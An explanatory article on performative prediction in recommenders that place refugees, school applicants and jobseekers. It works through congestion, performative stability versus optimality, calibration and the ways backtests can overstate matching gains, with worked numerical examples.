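# Performative prediction in recommenders that allocate people to places, schools and jobs

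## Recommenders that predict outcomes and steer people to places, schools and jobs

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, because people or institutions act on it. If a newspaper forecasts a petrol shortage, for example, drivers fill their tanks and cause one. Recommenders, which are software that suggests options to people, can also influence the outcomes they predict. Some predict how a person would fare in each of several towns, schools or jobs, and steer that person towards the option with the best prediction. When enough people take the advice, places fill up and competition increases, so the predicted outcomes may not occur. Resettlement agencies have used such recommenders since 2018, and asylum authorities, school districts and employment services have since tried them.

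Recommenders that steer people to places, schools and jobs base each recommendation on a number predicted for one person at one destination. In Switzerland, a placement officer has to send a refugee couple who have just received protection to one of 26 cantons. The officer's screen shows one canton, which software has picked using predictions of how much the couple would work in each. An eighth-grader in New York City has to choose from over 900 high school programs, each marked High, Medium or Low to show the school district's estimate of her chance of an offer. A man who has lost his job logs in to a public employment service and gets a list of vacancies ordered by his predicted chance of finding work.

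### From past records to a recommendation

The prediction is based on records of people who went before. In Switzerland these are the migration authority's files on earlier refugees and employers' reports of who worked in which months. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, describe how these records are used in GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. For each canton, the researchers fitted a separate ensemble of decision trees to predict the share of the first three years that a refugee would spend in work there. The models use only gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. The Swiss register has no standard entries for education or earlier jobs. Every new arrival gets 26 predictions, one for each canton,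 and the researchers refitted the models roughly every quarter as new records came in.

Such records can mislead if people chose their own destinations, because they may have gone to a town where a job was already waiting. This is less of a problem in the records that Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) use in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The records come from a large American resettlement agency, whose officers had placed refugees without family ties in a way unrelated to how well they would do. If similar refugees then found work more often in one town than in another, the difference is most likely due to the towns.

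Families move together, so somebody has to decide how to combine the predictions for their members. The Swiss version of GeoMatch averages the adults' chances of finding work. *Location matching on shaky grounds* (Strasser Ceballos and Kern, 2025) reports that the American version uses the chance that at least one member finds work, while Annie MOORE, a rival tool that university researchers built for the resettlement agency HIAS, adds the chances up. For a couple with chances of 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.40, the chance of at least one job is 0.65 (if the two chances are independent) and the sum is 0.80. The choice of method affects who gets a good slot. Adding the chances favours households with two potential earners, because each earner's chance raises the total.

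The last step turns predictions into recommendations. Suppose three single refugees arrive and three towns have one slot each. The table gives each person's predicted chance of being in work after a year; the names and numbers are invented.

| | Norton | Lakeby | Hillam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Yusuf | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Leila | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A ranked list would put Norton first for all three, but Norton has one slot. An officer who places people in order of arrival, each in the best town left, sends Amina to Norton, Yusuf to Lakeby and Leila to Hillam. The expected number of jobs is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 1.20. Choosing at random among the six possible placements gives 1.18 on average. The best placement sends Yusuf to Norton, Amina to Lakeby and Leila to Hillam, for a total of 1.40. Amina has the highest predicted chance of a job in Norton but isn't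 sent there. Going to Lakeby instead lowers her chance by 0.10, while going to Norton instead of Lakeby raises Yusuf's by 0.30.

In general, let $p_{ik}$ be person $i$'s predicted chance at destination $k$, $g_i$ the destination person $i$ gets, and $c_k$ the number of slots at $k$. The optimiser chooses the assignment $g$ that maximises $\sum_i p_{i,g_i}$ while sending no more than $c_k$ people to each $k$.

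The gain in the example comes entirely from how well particular people fit particular places, not from Norton being a good town. If each town raised everyone's chance equally, even if some towns raised it more than others, all six assignments would have the same total, because every slot is filled in each of them. In Switzerland, quotas likewise fix how many refugees go to each canton, and the tool changes only which refugees go where.

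In practice, people arrive at different times. If Amina's case reaches the officer on Monday, the software has to weigh giving her a place in Norton against saving it for someone like Yusuf, who may arrive on Thursday or not at all. The Swiss version of GeoMatch handles this by simulating future cases and picking the canton that least disrupts the slots later cases are likely to need.

Other designs leave out the optimiser. *Leveraging the Power of Place* (Ferwerda, Adams-Cohen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a decision helper for skilled immigrants to Canada. Each user names the places they would refuse, and the tool ranks the rest by predicted earnings. With a list like that, Amina, Yusuf and Leila would all see Norton at the top.

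### Who decides, and how many fit

An immigrant to Canada may read the list and move to Toronto anyway. A refugee in Switzerland has much less say, because the authority considers preferences only in narrow legal exceptions, such as close family ties or health needs. The software's recommendation is therefore, in practice, an assignment for the family. The officer can overrule it, but it is doubtful how much this veto adds. In the Swiss trial, officers followed about 97% of the optimiser's recommendations and about 97% of those drawn at random to imitate the old procedure, without being able to tell which was which.

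The adoption rate is the share of people who follow a recommendation they receive. It matters a great deal for performative prediction because a recommendation changes outcomes only if some people follow it. An official assignment moves nearly everyone it covers, and its administrators know in advance how many people will go to each place, but demand is harder to plan for when people can ignore the advice. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a New York trial in which 16.4% of the students who received school recommendations ranked a recommended program. A designer who expected 5% or 50% would have badly misjudged the extra demand.

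The effect of the extra demand depends on capacity, the number of people a destination can take. A school program has a fixed number of seats and rejects further applicants once they are filled. A local labour market reaches its limit gradually. For example, each newcomer looking for kitchen work in a town makes the search a little longer for the others. Congestion is the fall in each person's chance of success at a destination as more people go there.

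A Swiss canton has both a fixed quota, roughly proportional to its population, and a labour market that may tighten well before the quota is full or long after. American resettlement agencies face a limit somewhere between these two, because their local staff can look after only so many new families at once. At one agency, staff tracked recent placements in their own spreadsheet to avoid overloading a site, until the GeoMatch team added the count to the tool's screen, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*.

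New York assigns students to schools by deferred acceptance, a standard algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It uses students' ranked lists, schools' priorities and seat limits. In the first round, every student applies to the first school on her list. Each school ranks its applicants by priority, which may depend on grades or a lottery number, provisionally holds as many as it has seats for, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, which compares them with the students it already holds and may reject some of those instead. The rounds continue until no rejected student has another school left to apply to. Acceptance is called "deferred" because the held places become final only then. A student loses nothing by ranking a very popular school first, because if it rejects her, her second school will judge her exactly as if she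 had ranked it first.

When a school has more applicants than seats, admission depends on the cutoff, which is the priority of the last student to keep a seat. New York's labels are in effect predictions of whether a student will fall above or below it. The district tells applicants that High means a chance of at least 99% and Low a chance below 1%. But the cutoff depends on who applies. If fifty more students with better priority list the school and would take a seat there, the cutoff rises, and some students who were just above it end up below. Recommendations can therefore move the cutoff by changing the lists that students submit to the assignment algorithm.

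### Which systems exist and which still run

Strasser Ceballos and Kern count four major tools for placing refugees. The two that started in Germany, Match'In and Re:Match, make no predictions. They score how well what refugees say they want fits what municipalities say they can offer. They belong on the list because they make the same placement decision using a different method. A popular town can still fill up, but the crowding can't make an employment forecast wrong because these tools don't make one.

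| System | Where and for whom | What it predicts | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMatch | Refugees in Switzerland, the Netherlands and the US; immigrants to Canada | Employment or earnings | 2020 |
| Annie MOORE | Refugees whom HIAS places in the US | Employment after 90 days | 2018 |
| Match'In | Asylum seekers in four German states | Nothing; matches preferences | 2023 |
| Re:Match | Ukrainians moving to eight German municipalities | Nothing; matches preferences | 2022 |
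| Offer likelihoods | All applicants to New York City high schools | Chance of an offer | 2024 |

GeoMatch has spread furthest. It has helped to match over 15,000 migrants across the four countries, according to Stanford Woods Institute's *GeoMatch* (2026). The Swiss trial covered placements up to June 2023, and Stanford Impact Labs describes pilots with both the Swiss and the Dutch governments as under way. The Dutch pilot began in 2024. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) examined it in *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, using freedom-of-information requests and close reading of documents, and concluded that the tool makes it harder for refugees and reception officers to contest a decision. They want the authorities to reconsider its use until this problem is resolved. Stanford Impact Labs answers such concerns by noting that officers have the right to override any recommendation. The 97% rate at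 which Swiss officers followed recommendations gives the critics some support, though officers followed random recommendations just as readily and may have had little information on which to base an objection.

Global Refuge, a resettlement agency, launched GeoMatch in the United States in April 2023. Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* explains that the first version aimed to save staff time and balance caseloads across sites, with employment recommendations to follow. The American deployment therefore did not initially steer anyone by predicted outcome. HIAS had already been using Annie MOORE for years when GeoMatch launched.

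Both agencies now have far fewer refugees to place. The Trump administration suspended the refugee admissions programme in January 2025 and cancelled the resettlement agencies' federal funding a month later (Forum Together, *Reshaping Refuge*, 2026). The country admitted just over 10,000 refugees in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, against about 38,000 in all of fiscal 2025 (Dayak, *Refugee admissions to the U.S. are dropping sharply in Trump’s second term*, 2026). A federal appeals court ruled in March 2026 that the government must reinstate its agreements with the agencies, but the ruling concerned services for refugees already in the country and left the suspension in place (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Must Fund US Refugee Resettlement Groups*, 2026). In September, HIAS (2026) protested at reports that admissions for 2027 would again go mainly to white South Africans.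 It is unclear whether either agency still uses its software to place people. The software would also help less with so few arrivals, because the gains from matching grow with the number of people and slots it can rearrange.

The German pilots ran until 2024. Re:Match published results for its first phase, but Match'In had published none by mid-2025. New York's labels, by contrast, are part of the ordinary application process, and every applicant has had them since the 2024–25 admissions round.

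For jobs, the examples come from research projects with public employment services. Chiang and colleagues mention a project in France whose recommendations take congestion into account. They also mention a test in Denmark of online job-search advice, whose benefits shrank as more people received it.

### The assumption that other people don't matter

In the worked example, Yusuf's chance of a job in Norton is 0.55 regardless of who else lives there. Most of these systems make the same assumption, usually without stating it, but Bansak and colleagues state it in their study of the American data: "We assume no interference (SUTVA)". SUTVA, the stable unit treatment value assumption, rules out spillovers, which are the effects of treating one person on the outcomes of others.

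Person $i$'s outcome could depend on where everybody goes, $Y_i(g_1, \dots, g_N)$. The assumption replaces this with $Y_i(g_i)$, which depends only on where $i$ goes. Researchers make it because it leaves far fewer outcomes to estimate. Three people can be placed in three towns in 27 ways (ignoring the slot limits), so Yusuf could have 27 different chances of work, and the assumption cuts them to three. With 2,000 people and 26 cantons, there are $26^{2000}$ combinations, and no set of past records could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

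The assumption is closer to the truth for some systems than for others. It may do little harm in Switzerland, where the tool doesn't change how many refugees from each main origin group go to each canton. The mix can still change in other ways, for instance if one canton gets most of the young single men. The assumption is riskier for advice that sends people wherever they would do best. Chiang and colleagues dropped it for their New York recommendations and capped how many students they recommended each program to.

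The slot limits in an optimiser don't solve the problem. If Norton had forty slots, the software could send forty people there and still use the same prediction of 0.55 for Yusuf as if he were the only newcomer looking for work in the town.

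## How acting on a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. Forecasting an eclipse, by contrast, doesn't affect when it happens. One of his illustrations was a chase between Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, in which each prediction gives one of them a reason to make it false. Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, and Moriarty plans to catch him there. Holmes foresees this and decides to get off at an earlier station, but Moriarty can foresee that too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover.

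Acting on a prediction can make it false or help make it true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps her out. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and he dies. A forecast that draws a crowd to a town tends to make itself false, like the prediction that the first patient would return.

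### Public forecasts that come true

In 1954, three critics replied to Morgenstern on whether a public prediction could change what people do and still come true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about price forecasts, distinguished private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and change nothing, from public ones, which can alter events. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can change votes because some people like to join the winning side and others support the underdog.

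Let $\hat y$ be the published forecast and $y$ the outcome, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A response function $R$ gives the outcome that follows each forecast, so $y = R(\hat y)$. The forecast comes true if $\hat y = R(\hat y)$, which makes it a fixed point of $R$. Suppose that a candidate's supporters stay at home when the polls look good, and that she ends up with a share $R(\hat y) = 0.75 - 0.5\hat y$ of the vote. A poll that puts her on 60% leads to a result of 45%, so it is 15 points too high. The only poll that comes true is one that puts her on 50%, the fixed point of $R$.

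At least one forecast stays correct after people act on it if $R$, the function from forecast to outcome, is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the curve of outcomes must meet the line where outcome and forecast are equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

A correct forecast may be hard to find even when we know one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know $R$, which includes how far people will believe the forecast, but may never learn it. Jordan (1980) found a limit to the existence result in *On the predictability of economic events*. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class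 of data.

Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about forecasting when many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake and settle into a pattern that a forecaster can announce correctly without knowing how many people will believe the announcement. Newcomers who avoid crowded towns are in a similar position, but a refugee family may move only once and so, unlike a driver, may not get to act on what it learns from a mistake.

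### The distribution map

Machine learning researchers largely ignored the problem until 2020. The standard method fits a model to past data and assumes that future data will come from the same source, whatever the model predicts. When that assumption fails, the data the model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Engineers call this distribution shift, and they usually respond by retraining the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treated the model itself as a cause of the shift.

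Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $z = (u, y)$ be a data point made up of a person's characteristics $u$ and outcome $y$. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ gives, for each model that somebody might deploy, the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that the world would then produce. If predictions have no influence, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ scores the model on one data point, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and the risk is the average loss over a distribution:

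$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

A model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})).$$

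It is performatively optimal if it does best once the effect of deploying it is counted:

$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

An analyst can check stability by collecting data after deployment, fitting the best model to them and seeing whether it beats the current one. Optimality is much harder to check, because the analyst would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it, even though another model might do much better if deployed.

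Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecaster announces 50%, and each extra percentage point in the announcement adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecaster who overlooks this effect announces 70%, and the coin lands heads 74% of the time. An announcement of 75% is stable because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the announcement with the lowest expected squared error is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The higher announcement makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.183. In general, if $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the announcement's effect, the stable forecast is $\tfrac12 + \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$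 and the optimal one is $\tfrac12 + \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Here both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.2.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a general point from this. If $\phi$ is the model in use now, the performative risk of a new model $\theta$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

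A forecaster can lower its error either by learning to predict the world as it is or by steering the world into a state that is easier to predict. On the data produced by announcing 75%, a forecast of 83% has an error of 0.194, compared with 0.1875 for a forecast of 75%. But announcing 83% changes the outcomes, which lowers that forecast's error by 0.011 to 0.183.

Perdomo and colleagues gave conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. They also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably curved. Otherwise, a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

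The basic framework assumes that the world settles into $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ after deployment and that the same model always leads to the same data, but it doesn't model how long this takes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) contrasts car traffic, which adjusts to new route advice within hours, with loan applicants, who may take years to work out how to respond to a bank's model. Refugee placement is also slow. The Swiss version of GeoMatch predicts employment over three years, so the full effect of one year's placements takes at least that long to appear in the records.

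### Predictions that affect one person at a time

A distribution map can take almost any form, which makes the best model hard to find. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) study a simpler case. Their example is an early-warning system that predicts whether each student will graduate, so that schools can help those at risk. The prediction can change a student's chance of graduating but not her past test scores. Under outcome performativity, a fixed function $p^*(u, \hat y)$ gives the chance of a good outcome for a person with characteristics $u$ who receives prediction or decision $\hat y$, regardless of the predictions other people receive.

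Learning good decision rules is much easier when a forecast can change a person's outcome but not the features used to make the forecast. Kim and Perdomo show that in this setting, if an experimenter assigns decisions at random and records the outcomes, ordinary machine-learning methods can find nearly optimal decision rules, and one predictor can serve many different goals. These goals can conflict. For example, let $\hat y$ be the forecast and let $y$ be 1 if a student graduates and 0 otherwise. One user might want accurate forecasts and choose the squared error $(\hat y - y)^2$ as the loss, while another wants students to graduate and chooses $1 - y$, which ignores accuracy.

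But even in the school example, the assumption holds only if there is enough help for every student who needs it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a school has limited resources, so extra help for one student may leave less for another. According to *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024), most earlier research left out such dependence among the people whose outcomes a model predicts.

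### Two towns and 100 newcomers

Suppose that 100 newcomers with identical prospects can go to town A or town B. If $x$ of them go to A and the rest to B, each person's chance of a job is

$$p_A(x) = 0.70 - 0.004x \qquad\text{in A,}$$

$$p_B(x) = 0.50 - 0.001(100 - x) \qquad\text{in B.}$$

Town A has more to offer the first arrivals but gets crowded faster. Each additional newcomer lowers everyone's chance there by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in B. The expected number of people in work is

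$$J(x) = x\,p_A(x) + (100 - x)\,p_B(x) = 40 + 0.4x - 0.005x^2.$$

| Newcomers in A | Chance in A | Chance in B | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 46 |
| 40 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 48 |
| 60 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 46 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50, but nobody is there | 30 |

In the first year, nobody publishes a forecast. Twenty people go to A and 80 go to B. The chance of finding work is 0.62 in A and 0.42 in B, so on average 46 people find work (12.4 in A and 33.6 in B). An analyst fits a model that reproduces these records perfectly. The next year, another 100 newcomers see its forecast of 0.62 for A and 0.42 for B. If they all go to A, the chance there falls to 0.30 and 30 find work, 16 fewer than in the first year, even though each newcomer made a sensible choice given the forecast.

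Outcome performativity can't describe this. The newcomers are identical and all of them received the same advice, so $p^*(u, \hat y)$ would have to be a single number. But the chance of a job after being told to go to A could be 0.62 or 0.30, depending on what the others were told. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the problem as an inequality. If $f$ is the new model and $\hat Y_i$ the prediction for person $i$, then with spillovers

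$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{deploy } f \text{ for everyone})] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid \mathrm{do}(\hat Y_i = f(u_i))].$$

The "do" marks a deliberate change rather than an observed one. Sending just one of the 80 people in B to A brings the number in A to 21 and raises that person's chance from 0.42 to 0.616. Giving everyone the same advice lowers it to 0.30. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add that models trained on data from whole populations can capture some of these spillovers by accident, whereas models built from changes to one person at a time will miss them.

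The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ can represent congestion because it maps a whole model to data for a whole population. Here, a model is a pair of published chances, one per town, and $\mathcal{D}$ depends on how many people go to A under each pair. But congestion rules out the shortcut of learning about each person separately.

Suppose the analyst learns from the bad year and publishes 0.46 for both towns. The newcomers then have no reason to prefer either town and happen to split 60 to 40. Both forecasts come true. Nobody gains by moving, since a person who switched from B to A would lower the chance of finding work in A to 0.456. A new model fitted to these records would again predict 0.46 for both towns, so the model is performatively stable. But 46 people find work, the same number as in the first year, when there was no forecast.

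The best split is 40 in A and 60 in B, with 48 in work. To see why 60 in A is too many, move one person from A to B. The mover's own chance drops by 0.001. The 59 people who stay in A each gain 0.004, or 0.236 jobs between them, and the 40 already in B each lose 0.001, or 0.040 in total. On balance the move creates 0.195 jobs, and the whole gain goes to people who didn't move. A newcomer choosing a town has no reason to count these effects on others, and a forecast of the newcomer's own chance leaves them out. (Each further arrival in A adds less to the total than the one before; some refugee-matching models build in a similar property under the name of submodularity.)

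The best split gives people in A a chance of 0.54 and people in B only 0.44, a difference that the total doesn't show. People in B therefore have a good reason to move to A. An authority that assigns people to towns can hold the number in A at 40, but a website that publishes chances can do so only by limiting how many people see A at the top.

The adoption rate matters just as much, even when the model and its records stay the same. Suppose 20 people would go to A anyway, and a share $a$ of the other 80 follow the original forecast there, so $x = 20 + 80a$. If a quarter follow it, 40 people end up in A and the forecast happens to produce the best split. If half do, the forecast has no benefit, and if three-quarters do, only 40 people find work.

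### When the best advice is a false forecast

The forecast of 0.46 for both towns was correct only if exactly 60 people chose A when the towns looked equally good. If everybody goes wherever the forecast is higher, the number choosing A jumps as soon as one forecast overtakes the other, and the continuity condition from the 1950s fails. Suppose instead that people respond gradually, with 50 choosing A when the forecasts are equal and two more for every percentage point by which A is ahead. A forecast of 0.48 for A and 0.455 for B is then correct, because the gap of 2.5 points brings 55 people to A, which produces exactly those chances. On average, 46.9 people find work.

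With Kim and Perdomo's second kind of loss, $1-y$, the optimal model is whichever one leads 40 people to A, since that split puts the most people into work. Given the gradual response, the model's public forecast must wrongly put A five points behind B, when A would actually be ten points ahead.

Judging the model by squared error can make matters even worse. In the earlier example, where newcomers all choose the town with the higher forecast, suppose a model predicts 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Everyone goes to A, where 30% find work, as predicted. The forecast for B is far too low, but nobody goes there, so no new records reveal the error. When a forecast $p$ is correct, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at 0.30 and 0.248 at 0.46. The model that leaves 30 people in work therefore has a lower error than the one that leaves 46 in work. It is stable and, by squared error,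 performatively optimal. The case is extreme, since an analyst who still had the first year's records from B would notice that 0.20 is implausible, but it requires only that the model is fitted to just the latest data and scored only on outcomes that occur.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Forecasters usually test probabilities by calibration, which requires that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of finding work do find it. Multicalibration is stricter and requires this within many subgroups as well. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that meet the stricter test, however those predictions influence the outcomes. The method makes predictions in rounds, correcting them against past errors, then picks at random among the predictors from all the rounds.

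The result covers cases that the argument from the 1950s left out, in which a small change in a forecast makes the outcome jump. Such jumps are common in practice. For example, a school counsellor may help every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help. In this sense Perdomo's theorem is a strong answer to Morgenstern, because it shows that social forecasts can be right on average even when they change events.

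Perdomo's second, less encouraging result is that perfectly calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variance in outcomes, and so do nothing to separate the people who succeed from those who don't. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast can be right. But if the forecaster chooses at random, with equal probability, between 50% and a very slightly higher number, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% after the second. The errors cancel, so any test that treats such close forecasts almost alike will detect almost no error.

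The expected squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, the same as from forecasting 50% every time. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then follow the forecast 99 times out of 100. So the calibrated forecaster has the worst accuracy that any fixed forecast could give. Perdomo proves more generally that, for yes-or-no outcomes scored by squared error, predictions that pass a suitable multicalibration test are performatively stable, so methods that aim at calibration tend to produce stable predictions rather than optimal ones.

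If the event in his example is finding work, announcing a 100% chance puts 99% of people in jobs, while announcing 0% puts 1% in jobs. Both forecasts have an error of 0.01, so any measure of accuracy that treats the two kinds of mistake alike scores them equally.

No real labour market follows announcements so closely, and Perdomo built the case to prove what is possible. The two-town example is a milder version with ordinary congestion. When 60 people go to A, each of the 100 people has a 0.46 forecast probability of finding work, and 46 find it. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose a town or explain any of the difference between those who find work and those who don't.

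### What "accurate" means when a forecast guides a decision

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss employment offices that predict each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and use it to decide who gets training. A caseworker could take "high risk" to mean that the person will stay unemployed without help, or that the person will stay unemployed whatever anyone does. The first reading is a reason to offer the person training, while the second is a reason to give the place to someone else. If caseworkers adopt the second reading, the people they turn away are more likely to stay unemployed, so the prediction's accuracy would be partly a result of the decision to withhold help.

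Zezulka and Genin cite Swiss administrative data in which high-risk jobseekers were less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain most from them. A model trained on such records would learn to predict high risks that better programmes might have reduced.

In their second case, the reverse of the first, a model of deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the treatment had worked. The model was accurate about the past, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. A forecaster might try to repair the model by finding a prediction that stays true once doctors act on it. Predicting a high risk would lead to intensive treatment and good results, so the prediction would be too high, while predicting a low risk would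 lead to too little treatment, so the prediction would be too low. A prediction in between might lead to a middling level of treatment and come true, but patients with asthma would then do worse than they did before anyone had a model. The forecast of 0.46 in the two towns has the same defect, because it is correct as a result of people's reactions to it using up A's advantage.

Perdomo and others have suggested judging predictions by whether they steer people towards good outcomes. Zezulka and Genin object that this turns forecasts into a way of managing the people who read them. In their hypothetical example, modellers want more unemployed women in Graz to get training, so they adjust the women's risk scores, knowing how caseworkers there will respond. In time the caseworkers notice the shift and start to second-guess the scores, which changes the response the modellers were relying on.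 The forecast that put A five points behind B would have the same problem once newcomers discussed their experiences with each other. Another objection is political, because the modellers would have decided in advance what the scores should achieve, which is often what officials are still arguing about.

Zezulka and Genin propose predicting what would happen under each available decision, for example a jobseeker's chance of finding work with training and without it. These predictions are useful to people with different aims because they describe each option and don't depend on which one someone will choose. Tools like GeoMatch already do part of this by making a separate prediction for each person at every destination.

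Zezulka and Genin consider only predictions that affect the person they concern, for which one number per option is enough. Congestion requires a formula, because the number for each option also depends on how many people take it. In the two towns, "0.62 if you go to A" is correct only while about 20 people go there. The formula $0.70 - 0.004x$ is correct for any number of people $x$, and an authority could use it to find the best split without misleading anyone. But the formula requires an estimate of how much each additional person lowers the figure in each town. An agency that has always sent 20 people to A and 80 to B has seen only 0.62 and 0.42, which are compatible with any rate of decline.

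## Why backtests and small trials can mislead about use at scale

An agency that has always sent 20 people to A and 80 to B can still run a backtest, which uses its records to estimate what an algorithm would have achieved. In their report on the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues note that every earlier published figure for the benefits of algorithmic refugee matching came from a backtest. The estimated gains in employment ranged from 22% to 75% in the 2018 paper that introduced GeoMatch and a 2021 paper on Annie MOORE.

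### From old records to a predicted gain

Strasser Ceballos and Kern ran a backtest of GeoMatch's method for Germany, using 5,889 survey records of asylum seekers who arrived between 2013 and 2018. It had five steps:

1. They used the people who arrived up to 2015 for training and kept the later arrivals for testing.
2. For each of the 16 federal states, they fitted a model that predicts whether a person finds work within three years.
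3. They predicted every later arrival's chance of work in every state, and combined the chances within each family into the chance that at least one member finds work.
4. An optimiser reassigned the later arrivals to maximise the average predicted chance, sending each state as many cases as it had really received.
5. They averaged the predictions for the new placements and compared the result with the share of people who had actually found work.

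That share was 15% in reality and 31% in the backtest, a gain of nearly 98% on the unrounded figures.

Nobody moved, so the 31% comes entirely from the models. If the models are too optimistic about everyone, perhaps because the earlier arrivals found work more easily, the last step counts the excess as a benefit of matching. Strasser Ceballos and Kern report that their models predicted poorly, and they warn that a hypothetical test like this doesn't show that an algorithm would improve on Germany's current procedure.

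The study mainly examined how much the result depends on the outcome chosen. It repeated the exercise with a measure of social activity, based on factors such as club membership and how often people met others. About 88% of the refugees then went to a different state. The predicted gain in social activity rose from 14% to 56%, while the predicted gain in employment fell from 98% to 28%.

### Selection in past placements

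A backtest treats differences between towns in the records as effects of the towns. This is a mistake if officers placed people using information that the model doesn't have. Strasser Ceballos and Kern give the example of mental health needs, which Global Refuge considers when it places refugees. These needs can affect a person's chance of work, but GeoMatch has no data on them.

Suppose that in any town, 20% of refugees who need therapy find work, compared with 50% of other refugees. Officers send Arabic speakers who need therapy to a town whose clinic has an Arabic-speaking therapist, and they make up half of the Arabic speakers there. No other refugees need therapy. The records will show that 35% of Arabic speakers find work in the clinic town and 50% elsewhere, while speakers of other languages do equally well everywhere. An optimiser would therefore swap an Arabic speaker bound for the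 clinic town with a French speaker bound for another town, and the backtest would count 0.15 extra jobs. The true gain is zero, because the town doesn't affect anyone's chances of finding work.

If the clinic drew people of every language equally, the town would look worse for everyone by the same amount. This error would cancel out because every slot has to be filled. Selection produces a false gain in this kind of backtest only when it differs between groups that the model can tell apart.

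It is unclear how much of this happened in the American data. In their re-analysis, Bansak and colleagues rule it out based on their own checks and conversations with the agency, though some officers may have used characteristics that are also in the researchers' data. The records can't be used to check this because they omit the characteristics in dispute. The risk is smaller in Switzerland and Germany, where the authorities place people almost at random.

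### The winner's curse

Backtests have a second source of error, even when placements were random. Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in each of 26 cantons, and a model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the 26 predictions will be about 40% on average. Sending the refugee to that canton doesn't improve their chance of finding work, but a backtest that adds up predictions records a gain of ten points. Choosing the highest of many noisy predictions tends to pick out overestimates, a problem known as the winner's curse.

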